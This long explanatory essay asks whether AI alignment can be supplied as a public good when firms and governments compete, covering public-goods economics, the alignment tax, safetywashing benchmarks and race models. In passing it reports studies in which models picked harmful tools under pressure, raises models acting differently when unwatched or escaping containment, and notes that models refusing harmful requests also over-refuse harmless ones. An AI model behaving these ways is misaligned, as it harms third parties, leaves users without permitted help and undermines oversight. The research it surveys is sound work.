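# Can AI alignment be pursued as a public good when governments and AI firms have opposed interests?

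## What a public good is, and how interests can be opposed

AI alignment is work to make an artificial intelligence system's aims and behaviour match what people intend for it. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs does alignment work, and so does a researcher who looks for ways to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. People disagree about whether the intentions that count should be the developer's, the customer's, a government's or everyone's. Alignment is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control. Frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, do a good deal of alignment work, and governments pay for some of it or require it by law. These firms compete with one another, as do governments. Whether they can still supply alignment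 as a public good depends partly on which of two easily confused meanings of "public good" is intended.

### Two senses of "public good"

Economists define a public good as one that is non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable means that there is no practical way to keep others from benefiting. A street light is both, because it shines just as brightly when a second person walks by, and the householder who paid for it cannot switch it off for the neighbours alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson based his 1954 definition on the first feature, and Richard Musgrave added the second a few years later. A good can meet the definition regardless of who provides it or whether the community is better off for having it.

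The moral sense of "public good" is older, and philosophers usually call it the common good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes it as the facilities that members of a community provide for all members because they owe it to one another to care for certain shared interests. Standard examples are courts, parks, schools and freedom of speech. The obligation is essential to this sense, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could be excluded from the facilities.

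Something can therefore be a public good in one sense but not the other. Publicly funded health care serves the community, but to an economist it is a private good, because a clinic could turn people away and a doctor who is treating one patient cannot treat another. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the tariff as an example of the reverse. A tariff raises the price that every firm in the protected industry can charge, whether or not the firm lobbied for it, so it is a public good to that industry but a "public bad" to the people who buy its products. Olson thought the same of some military spending, which can protect one country and threaten another. *An economic analysis of the philosophical common good*, a more systematic comparison, sorted eight philosophical versions of the common good by the economist's two features and found that only four were public goods.

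The two features give four types of good:

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a bag of rice | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good, or common resource: fish in the sea | Public good: street lighting |

(The economist's "common good" in the lower left cell has nothing to do with the philosopher's; "common resource" avoids the clash.)

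A good can move from one of these cells to another. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. Anyone can use a scientific idea until somebody patents it. Similarly, a training technique that makes a model more reliable becomes available to every developer only when its inventor publishes it. Each part of alignment work therefore has to be classified separately.

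A good is also public only in relation to some group. Olson's example was a parade, which people living in tall buildings along the route can watch for free, while people in the stands have to buy tickets. He added that the group may be as large as the whole world or as small as two people. An agreement between two firms to warn each other of dangerous faults could be a public good for only those two firms.

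### How much to supply, and who pays

Someone shopping for rice keeps buying until the next bag is worth no more than its price. A public good needs a different rule, because a single unit serves everybody at once. Samuelson's condition is that the group should add up what one more unit would be worth to each member, and go on supplying the good until that sum has fallen to the cost of the unit:

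MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is each party's marginal benefit, the value to that party of one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of producing it. As Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* notes, another consumer of a pure public good adds nothing to the cost, so there is no reason to exclude anyone once the unit exists.

The difficulty is that nobody buys on the group's behalf. Suppose that a safety method costs 12 (in millions of dollars, say) and is worth 5 to each of three rival firms, because an accident at any one of them would turn the public against all three. Together they gain 15, which is more than the cost, and by Samuelson's reasoning they should have the method. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose 7. Sharing does not obviously help. If the firms that choose to pay split the cost equally, and one payer is enough to get the method built, each firm faces these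 net gains:

| | Neither rival pays | One rival pays | Both rivals pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This firm pays** | −7 | −1 | +1 |
| **This firm does not pay** | 0 | +5 | +5 |

In every column, the firm does better by not paying. All three firms reason this way, so none pays, the method is never developed, and each ends with 0 instead of the 1 it could have had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is one form of collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

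Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. Cowen, in *Public Goods*, gives the example of a fireworks show that people can watch from their own windows. The show may never take place, even if they would very much like to see it, because few of them will pay the organiser. Strictly, nobody rides free in that case or in the table's outcome, because no good is produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* therefore distinguishes cases where the incentive to hold back prevents a good altogether from cases where some parties produce it and others enjoy it without contributing.

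Olson applied this logic to groups in general, disputing the assumption of many social scientists that people with a common interest would act on it. He argued that the members of a group share an interest in having the benefit but "no common interest in paying the cost", and that in a large group one member's contribution makes too little difference to be worth making. Members of a small group can have more reason to contribute. David Hume had observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each can see that backing out would end the project, but that a thousand neighbours never could.

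Three firms are much closer to Hume's two neighbours than to the thousand. If a contract required each firm to pay 4 on condition that the others did too, each would be choosing between a gain of 1 and no gain, so each would have reason to sign. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) accepted that small groups can bargain their way to the best joint outcome, given time. The example therefore shows only that the firms will not produce the method through separate decisions; they could still produce it by agreement. But any one firm can obstruct the bargaining by holding out for a larger share of the gain, because the method is worth only 10 to the other two, less than its cost of 12. One firm might offer to pay only 2, leaving the others to pay 5 each and gain nothing.

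Suppose the method is instead worth 13 to one firm and still 5 to each of the others. That firm gains 1 even if it pays the whole 12, and its rivals get 5 each without paying. Olson's test is whether a member's share of the group's total benefit (here 13/23, or about 57 per cent) exceeds the ratio of the cost to that benefit (12/23, or about 52 per cent). This is the same as asking whether the good is worth more to that member than it costs. A group with such a member is a "privileged group". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the term to states, saying that a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone else as well. They add that great powers acting without coordination may also provoke one another into racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

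A privileged group still has two problems. First, its large member bears a disproportionate share of the burden. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and thought he saw it in the finances of NATO and the United Nations. The large member cannot easily threaten to stop paying, because it would lose the most if it did. Second, the group gets too little of the good. Suppose an improved version of the method costs a further 12 and is worth a further 10 to the large firm and 4 to each of its two rivals. The group would gain 18 for 12, but the large firm would lose 2 by paying for the improvement alone, so it stops at the basic version.

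Students in laboratory experiments contribute more to public goods than pure self-interest predicts. In a typical test, ten students each receive €10 and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each euro that a student puts in returns only 20 cents to that student, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that total contributions usually reach 40 to 60 per cent of the best possible level. They fall as the game goes on, though never to zero, and they rise when players can talk face to face. The assumption of pure self-interest may fit companies better, because their managers answer to shareholders, but a handful of firms that deal with one another year after year also have reasons to cooperate that strangers in a laboratory lack.

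### The parties and what they want

Parties whose interests are opposed on one matter may well agree on another. Olson pointed out that all the firms in a market want a high price, but their interests are directly opposed on output, since whatever one firm sells pushes the price down for the rest. The same firms may therefore want others to join them in lobbying for lower taxes, but want those competitors out of the market when they sell. Similarly, all frontier AI developers would lose from a disaster that discredited the industry, but each would like its rivals to spend the money and time on preventing it.

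Rival states want to avoid accidents that cross borders, but they also don't want to fall behind militarily or economically, and this affects what they are willing to share. Some safety techniques also make systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a country may keep such techniques to itself to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

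A state and its own firms often cooperate against foreign competitors, but their interests can conflict at home. The state wants security, tax revenue and sometimes the use of a firm's models for defence or policing, while the firm wants profit and the freedom to decide what its models will and will not do.

Users want a system that does as they ask, costs little and does not mislead them. Third parties, the people affected by a system they neither built nor chose to use, mainly want it not to harm them. Such harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. Because third parties aren't customers, they can't protest by refusing to buy. Users and third parties can also want opposite things from the same system. For example, a fraudster wants an assistant to comply with a request that the victim would want it to refuse.

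### Opposition over payment, over the version and over having it at all

The three firms in the example all want the method and disagree only about who pays for it. Any split of the cost in which no firm pays more than 5 would leave them all at least as well off as before.

Parties may instead agree that they want something but disagree about which version to have. Two states might each prefer a common standard for testing AI models to no standard, while each wants the standard that its own laboratories already meet. Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it in Thomas Hobbes's account of government, in which everyone is better off under some sovereign than under none, but different sovereigns suit different people, and fighting over the choice can leave them with no state. Non-excludability makes the disagreement worse, because people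 who want different levels of national defence must all live with the same one. To settle such a dispute, the parties need an accepted way of choosing, and an offer to share the cost does not provide one.

The conflict is deepest when a party does not want any version of the good. Suppose the method is worth 13 to the first firm, as before, but 5 to the second and −4 to the third, perhaps because it would make the third firm's product obsolete. The total is 14, still above the cost of 12. The first firm pays for the method, and the third is worse off by 4 and cannot opt out. Alignment could create a similar conflict. A technique that makes a model follow its operator's orders more faithfully benefits a government that runs the model, but may harm the dissidents whom the government uses it to track. Economists sometimes approve of such a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the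 losers, but the losers are still worse off if nobody compensates them.

Actual disputes mix all three, and a party may have reasons to present one as another. A firm that complains about the cost of a safety rule may really object to the rule's design, or to having any rule. A subsidy would resolve the complaint about cost but not the other objections.

### Supply without a shared motive

A public good is supplied when enough parties gain by paying for it or when someone can compel them to pay, so the parties need not want the same thing for the same reasons. Olson noted that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism, and that all of them rely on taxes. He also argued that conquerors first established law and order because a country without it has little to tax. British lighthouses relied on a milder form of compulsion.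 Charging ships for seeing a light was impractical, but ships had to come into port, and the ports collected the dues. Trade unions and professional associations similarly attach insurance or other private benefits to membership, which Olson called selective incentives.

Compulsion uses resources for inspections and penalties that would not be needed if everyone contributed willingly. It also requires someone with the power to compel. A government has that power over the firms in its territory, but no one has it over rival governments. They must either find that a safety measure is in their individual interest or make it so by rewarding and penalising one another.

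Philosophers of the common good also object that incentives cannot cover every case. During the Watergate scandal, President Nixon ordered the Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the President's conduct. Richardson resigned instead, harming his career in a way that no salary or penalty had been designed to offset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the episode to argue that even in well-designed institutions, doing the right thing will sometimes be against a person's own interests. This is likely to happen in safety work at a competitive firm too, for instance when an engineer finds a fault that no outsider would detect and that would delay a release.

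## Which parts of alignment are public goods

Only some parts of alignment are public goods in the economist's sense. Alignment work produces research papers, trade secrets and finished products. It uses up researchers' time and computing power, and if it succeeds, it makes a catastrophe less likely.

| Part of alignment | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Type of good |
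|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public good |
| Unpublished methods | No | Yes, while the secret lasts | Club good |
| Aligned model sold to customers | Slightly, since each answer uses computing power | Yes, by charging for access | Mostly a club good |
| Evaluation tools | Usually not | Only if the owner does not release them | Public or club good |
| Skilled staff and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
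| Lower chance of catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

A firm can keep a training method secret only until an employee leaves or a rival works it out. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to reach the whole field eventually, because AI researchers have traditionally published early and shared their code. That custom may weaken as the methods become more commercially valuable.

Evaluation tools test what a model can do and how it behaves. A high score means little once a developer has trained the model on the test questions, so some evaluators release their software but keep the questions private.

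An aligned model is excludable because the firm can close a customer's account, but people who are not customers also get some of the benefit. If the model refuses to help someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital gains, but the firm has no practical way to charge it.

The inputs to alignment research are private goods. When one laboratory is using a researcher's time or a computer chip, no other laboratory can use it. Anyone who wants to produce a public good from these inputs must pay the market price, in competition with firms that want them for profitable work.

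In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues sorted the candidates for public goods in AI safety into three levels. The technical level covers the safety and reliability of AI systems, together with open-source tests and safety protocols. The knowledge level covers scientific understanding and knowledge of how to govern AI. The institutional level covers working arrangements such as procedures for responding to an incident. Because the levels are divided by subject, each contains goods of more than one type. The paper concedes that states may withhold technical measures that also add to capability. It also concedes that knowledge may be free to read, but the expertise needed to apply it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. Finally, it acknowledges that the specialists who can carry out a good incident procedure may be in short supply, even though anyone can copy the procedure.

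The paper distinguishes the core good from the tools that produce it. Doses of vaccine are private goods, for example, but they can help end an epidemic, which is a public good. A world with safe AI systems would similarly benefit everyone, even if every tool that produced it were somebody's property. This is sound economics, but it shows only that the result would be public and leaves open whether anyone will share the tools. Blomquist and colleagues also concede that calling alignment a public good could do harm, by blurring the responsibility of the few firms and states that build the most advanced systems and by discouraging companies from paying for discoveries they would then have to give away.

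### How contributions combine

Even when a good is clearly public, it matters whose effort would increase it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. It can instead equal the largest single contribution, under a best-shot rule, or the smallest, under a weakest-link rule.

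Suppose three developers put in safety efforts of 9, 8 and 2. The table shows the level of safety that all three share, and what it becomes if one of them adds a unit of effort.

| Rule | Shared level now | Developer at 9 adds one | Developer at 8 adds one | Developer at 2 adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Best shot: max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Weakest link: min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

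Under the sum rule, it makes no difference who does the extra work, so the developer that can do it most cheaply should. Under the best-shot rule, only the leader's extra unit counts, and the 10 units that the other two have spent add nothing. In real research, though, nobody knows beforehand who will succeed, so some duplication is useful insurance. Under the weakest-link rule, the leader would waste money by going from 9 to 10 units and do better to pay for the laggard to go from 2 to 3.

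The rule also affects the temptation to free ride. If the developer at 2 stopped work, it would still get a level of 17 under the sum rule and the full 9 under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, it would bring the level down to 0 for everyone, itself included. Hirshleifer accordingly found that undersupply is milder than the standard theory predicts under the weakest-link rule and more severe under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play sequential games under all three rules, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions.

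However, any one party can keep a weakest-link good low for everyone. If the developer at 2 cares little about safety, it will stay at 2 however much the others spend on their own safety.

A research breakthrough fits the best-shot rule. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, nobody has to find it again. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Containment of dangerous models is a weakest-link problem, since a model that escapes or is stolen from the least careful laboratory can do damage everywhere. They compare this to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start in any of them.

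Broad testing comes closest to following the sum rule. Testers with different languages, professions and habits find different faults, so each adds to the total, although returns diminish as testers start to find the same ones. Blomquist and colleagues apply the sum rule to the joint development of standards for assessing safety. They warn that developers may move to places with lighter regulation, which suggests that enforcing those standards is partly a weakest-link problem too.

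Lowering the chance of catastrophe depends on several of these at once. If the developer at 9 publishes a better containment method, the best shot improves, but the world's level of containment stays at 2 until the developer at 2 adopts the method. Publication is therefore often not enough, and the leader may have to help a competitor use the method.

### What firms buy for themselves

Companies that use a model to write software or answer customers' questions want one that follows instructions and does not invent facts, and will pay more for it. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do some alignment work. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers took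 this up as a way to align models, and the leading developers adopted it because it also made a better product.

Other alignment work costs more than it earns. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI developer Anthropic made an early measurement of this tax for one of the easiest methods available. They gave models a 4,600-word prompt before each task, containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful and honest assistant. The models ranged from about 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Small models tended to do worse at tasks such as programming with the prompt, but large ones did about as well with it as without it, so for them the tax was little or nothing. But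 Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have significant limits as a way of aligning models, and the small tax they found is weak evidence about the tax for harder methods.

Researchers have since found a tax on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance that safety training causes:

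Safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), if this is positive, and otherwise zero

Here J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, and θ₀ and θ are its parameters before and after safety training. The tax is 4 points if performance falls from 80 to 76 per cent, and zero if it stays at 80.

The size of the tax depends on how the developer trains the model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes some of the loss to training examples that came from people or other models and don't match the way the model being trained reasons. It proposes rewriting the examples to match. Other groups have avoided changing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviewed work of this kind and recommended measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Reasoning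 scores capture only part of the tax, which also includes salaries, computing power and weeks of delay. A developer may bear all of these even if the model's score doesn't change.

Some writers call safety work that pays for itself an alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax. Human feedback was one, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can be another when it helps engineers find faults that customers would have complained about.

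A developer acting for profit will do the work that brings in more than it costs. For example, it might consider two projects that cost 4 each. Making the model invent facts less often would earn the developer 6 in extra sales. Checking whether the model behaves differently when it has no sign that anyone is watching would earn the developer 1 and be worth 10 to everyone else. The developer funds the first project but not the second, even though the second would be worth 11 in total and cost only 4.

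The market therefore leaves undone the work that mostly benefits people other than the buyer and seller. This includes looking for rare failures that customers would never notice, protecting third parties when a customer would prefer the model to comply, preparing for systems more powerful than any now on sale, and helping competitors contain their models. Public money would do the most good if spent on this work, as long as it did not merely replace what firms would have spent anyway.

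The line between paid and unpaid work can shift. A well-publicised accident can make customers care about a fault they used to ignore, and a legal penalty can make a developer care about people who are not its customers.

### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

Neglected alignment work can be hard for a funder to recognise because many techniques improve both safety and capability. Human feedback made models less likely to produce abuse and also better at following complicated instructions. Safety work can also depend on capability, since an AI system must be good at reasoning to check another system's work. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox".

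They think some work can be kept separate from capability research, including shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting and tools that detect harmful content. They contrast this with technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing systems that may outperform their overseers. Their own examples show that the two groups are hard to separate. Evaluation frameworks appear in both, and interpretability tools are listed as credibly separable from capability even though they earlier used interpretability as an example of a safety advance that could also lead to riskier applications.

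*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers for a developer or government that shares safety work with a rival. Joint work may make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in ways that a participant considers harmful. It may help the rival more than it helps the party that shares, which worries a country in the lead. It may reveal secrets about things other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid, which researchers need to know to judge whether a model could attack it. And it may let the rival do deliberate damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

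The dangers vary by area, and Bucknall and colleagues thought that rivals could cooperate most easily on verification and protocols. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. A method for checking that figure need not improve anyone's models. The parties can also limit inspections to facts they have agreed to disclose, though an inspector inside a data centre might still learn something about its security. Protocols are written procedures that mostly record what every party already knows. The main worry is that one party will shape them to its own advantage.

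Cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations looked harder. The computers that run a large safety experiment can also train a dangerous system, and tests of whether a model could help make a biological or nuclear weapon can draw on government secrets. Bucknall and colleagues did not advise against cooperation in either area. Their ranking is a judgement, since they assessed the dangers by argument and example without trying to measure them.

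This complicates the advice that follows from the weakest-link rule. The developer at 9 gains safety by helping the developer at 2 with containment, but if the help also improves the weaker developer's models, the developer at 9 has to weigh that gain against strengthening a competitor.

### What safety tests measure

The overlap between safety and capability shows up in benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how far a model's results on safety benchmarks reflect its general ability. To measure general ability, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and each model's position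 on it became its "capabilities score".

Next they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capabilities score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
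|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

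The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the benchmarks in the top three rows measure capability about as well as the capability tests themselves do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are highly correlated with general capability or the computing power used in training. They warned that this lets people present gains in capability as gains in safety, which they called "safetywashing". Companies do it to look responsible and researchers to win grants. Work by a well-known safety team may also pass as safety research regardless of its content.

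The positive correlations are mildly reassuring for the supply of public goods. If a desirable property improves whenever models become more capable, commercial competition will deliver it, and a subsidy would be largely wasted. The negative correlations are not reassuring, because competition won't deliver properties such as resistance to misuse in the same way. As models became more capable, they learned more that could be useful to an attacker and became more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

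The correlations compare different models, so they do not show that any particular safety technique makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues used MT-Bench to represent alignment, but it rates the quality of answers to 80 multi-part questions. It cannot show whether a model's aims would match its developer's intentions in untested situations, which is the part of alignment that customers are least able to judge for themselves.

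*One Capability or Many?* (2026) confirmed the dominant role of general ability in more recent frontier models, finding that a single dimension explained 79.4 per cent of the variation in their scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest new study of safety benchmarks, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other tests of the same property. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

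Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, correlates more with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found the same for the BBQ questions whose answer is in the text, but not for the ambiguous ones. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that a developer reports when it releases a model.

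For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the link to capability is less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark on which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general-knowledge exam when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model correctly cleared a safe record. The choice of models also mattered. Among seven models, those that raised fewer false alarms on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The correlation of −0.35 that *ELBench* (2026) reports between safety and general capability therefore calls for caution, because it covers only nine models.

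Other experiments suggest that more capable models do not necessarily behave better. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models tasks that they could complete with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors, while the researchers added pressures such as a deadline or a shortage of money. How often a model used the harmful tool had little to do with its general capability. The harmful tool's name mattered a good deal. When the name sounded innocent, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent on the measure of harmful choices, although the tool's description and the warnings about it were unchanged. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two models with strong reasoning skills did markedly worse on safety tasks than models trained specifically for safety.

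The benchmarks whose scores don't depend on capability also don't all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) re-examined nine of the benchmarks studied by Ren and colleagues and found that many were barely related to one another, apart from the three that test resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Customers notice when a model refuses a reasonable request, and they can switch to a competitor, whereas the people protected when a model refuses a harmful request usually never learn of it.

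## How competition leads developers to spend too little on safety

A developer's commercial reasons for doing alignment work weaken when it also has to reach the market before its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while working at OpenAI. They began with ordinary markets, where commercial incentives keep products fairly safe. Buyers who can judge a product pay less for a dangerous one, people it injures can sue, and regulators can fine the maker. A firm that expects to be in business for decades will spend money on safety for these reasons alone.

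These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, and even its developers have trouble predicting when it will fail. Many of the harms fall on third parties. A big enough disaster would cost more than the developer owns, and a company that cares only about profit has no reason to weigh the part of the loss it could never pay.

Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish will earn the most. One of them skips a month of safety tests, which makes it more likely to finish first and the others less likely. The others then skip a month too, which roughly restores the original order but leaves every system riskier. Each company can still gain by cutting a little more testing. Askell and colleagues point out that this could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

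A price war has the same structure as a race to cut safety. Each shop undercuts the others, and they all make less profit and would like to stop. But their customers gain, and competition law forbids the shops from agreeing to end the war. In a race to cut safety, the public loses along with the firms. An agreement to keep up testing could still let the firms compete on everything else, including research.

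Drug companies also profit from releasing products early, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and wary customers have raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. Six years later, Grey and Segerie (2025) drew the same comparison in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and judged that approval processes for most AI applications were still minimal or nonexistent.

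The argument holds only if being first brings an advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think they usually do better than pioneers. Askell and colleagues accept this and say they are analyzing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Even then, a firm may keep up its safety spending if it trusts its rival to do the same. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful is the better choice when

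p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a is the firm's payoff if both firms are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both cut corners. With payoffs of 6, 0, 5 and 2, the firm does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If a fine reduces c from 5 to 4, that threshold falls to one-half. If c were 7, the firm would do better by cutting corners even if it fully trusted its rival. Cooperation therefore becomes easier when trust rises, when a or b rises, or when c or d falls. OpenAI tried to change these conditions in 2018 by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced AI before it did.

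### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to the bottom mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

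Take first the case where no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(e·n)

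If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity between them both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two other cases as well, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where every team knows them all. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

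| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9, while one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities can't tell when the race is close, so they don't reduce safety in response. The result doesn't hold in every case, as the bottom row of the table shows. With less enmity and little difference in skill, a race in which every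 team knows every capability can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead might raise the chance of winning only slightly. Two states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less. Albert Einstein, for example, later said that he would not have supported work on the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, unless small leads are so nearly decisive that the danger from close races outweighs the relief from uneven ones.

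### A safety threshold that rises over time

In these models each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch one another, slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which was prompted by a September 2026 proposal to pace frontier development. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them.

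At every moment, each of the two firms picks a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that ends all profits for both. The hazard stays the same or grows as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold, and pausing removes it only once the threshold has caught up.

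Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Profit grows with the firm's own capability at rate α and shrinks with the rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Each maximises its expected profits, discounted at rate r for the time it has to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh compared two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides how far to go before waiting for the follower. Two firms that are level at the threshold both move at speed g and never cross it. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing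 from the threshold worth the same as it is under the true hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Suppose the hazard is constant, the discount rate is 0.05 a year, the net growth of profit α − β is 0.04 and g is 0.5. If the two firms pace together, their profits grow at half the full rate, or 0.02 a year, with no risk, and each firm is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33, times its current annual profit. If they race together, profits grow at the full 0.04 but may end at any time, and each firm is worth 1/(0.01 + hazard) times its current annual profit. That multiple is 50 at a hazard of 0.01 and 25 at a hazard of 0.03. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.02.

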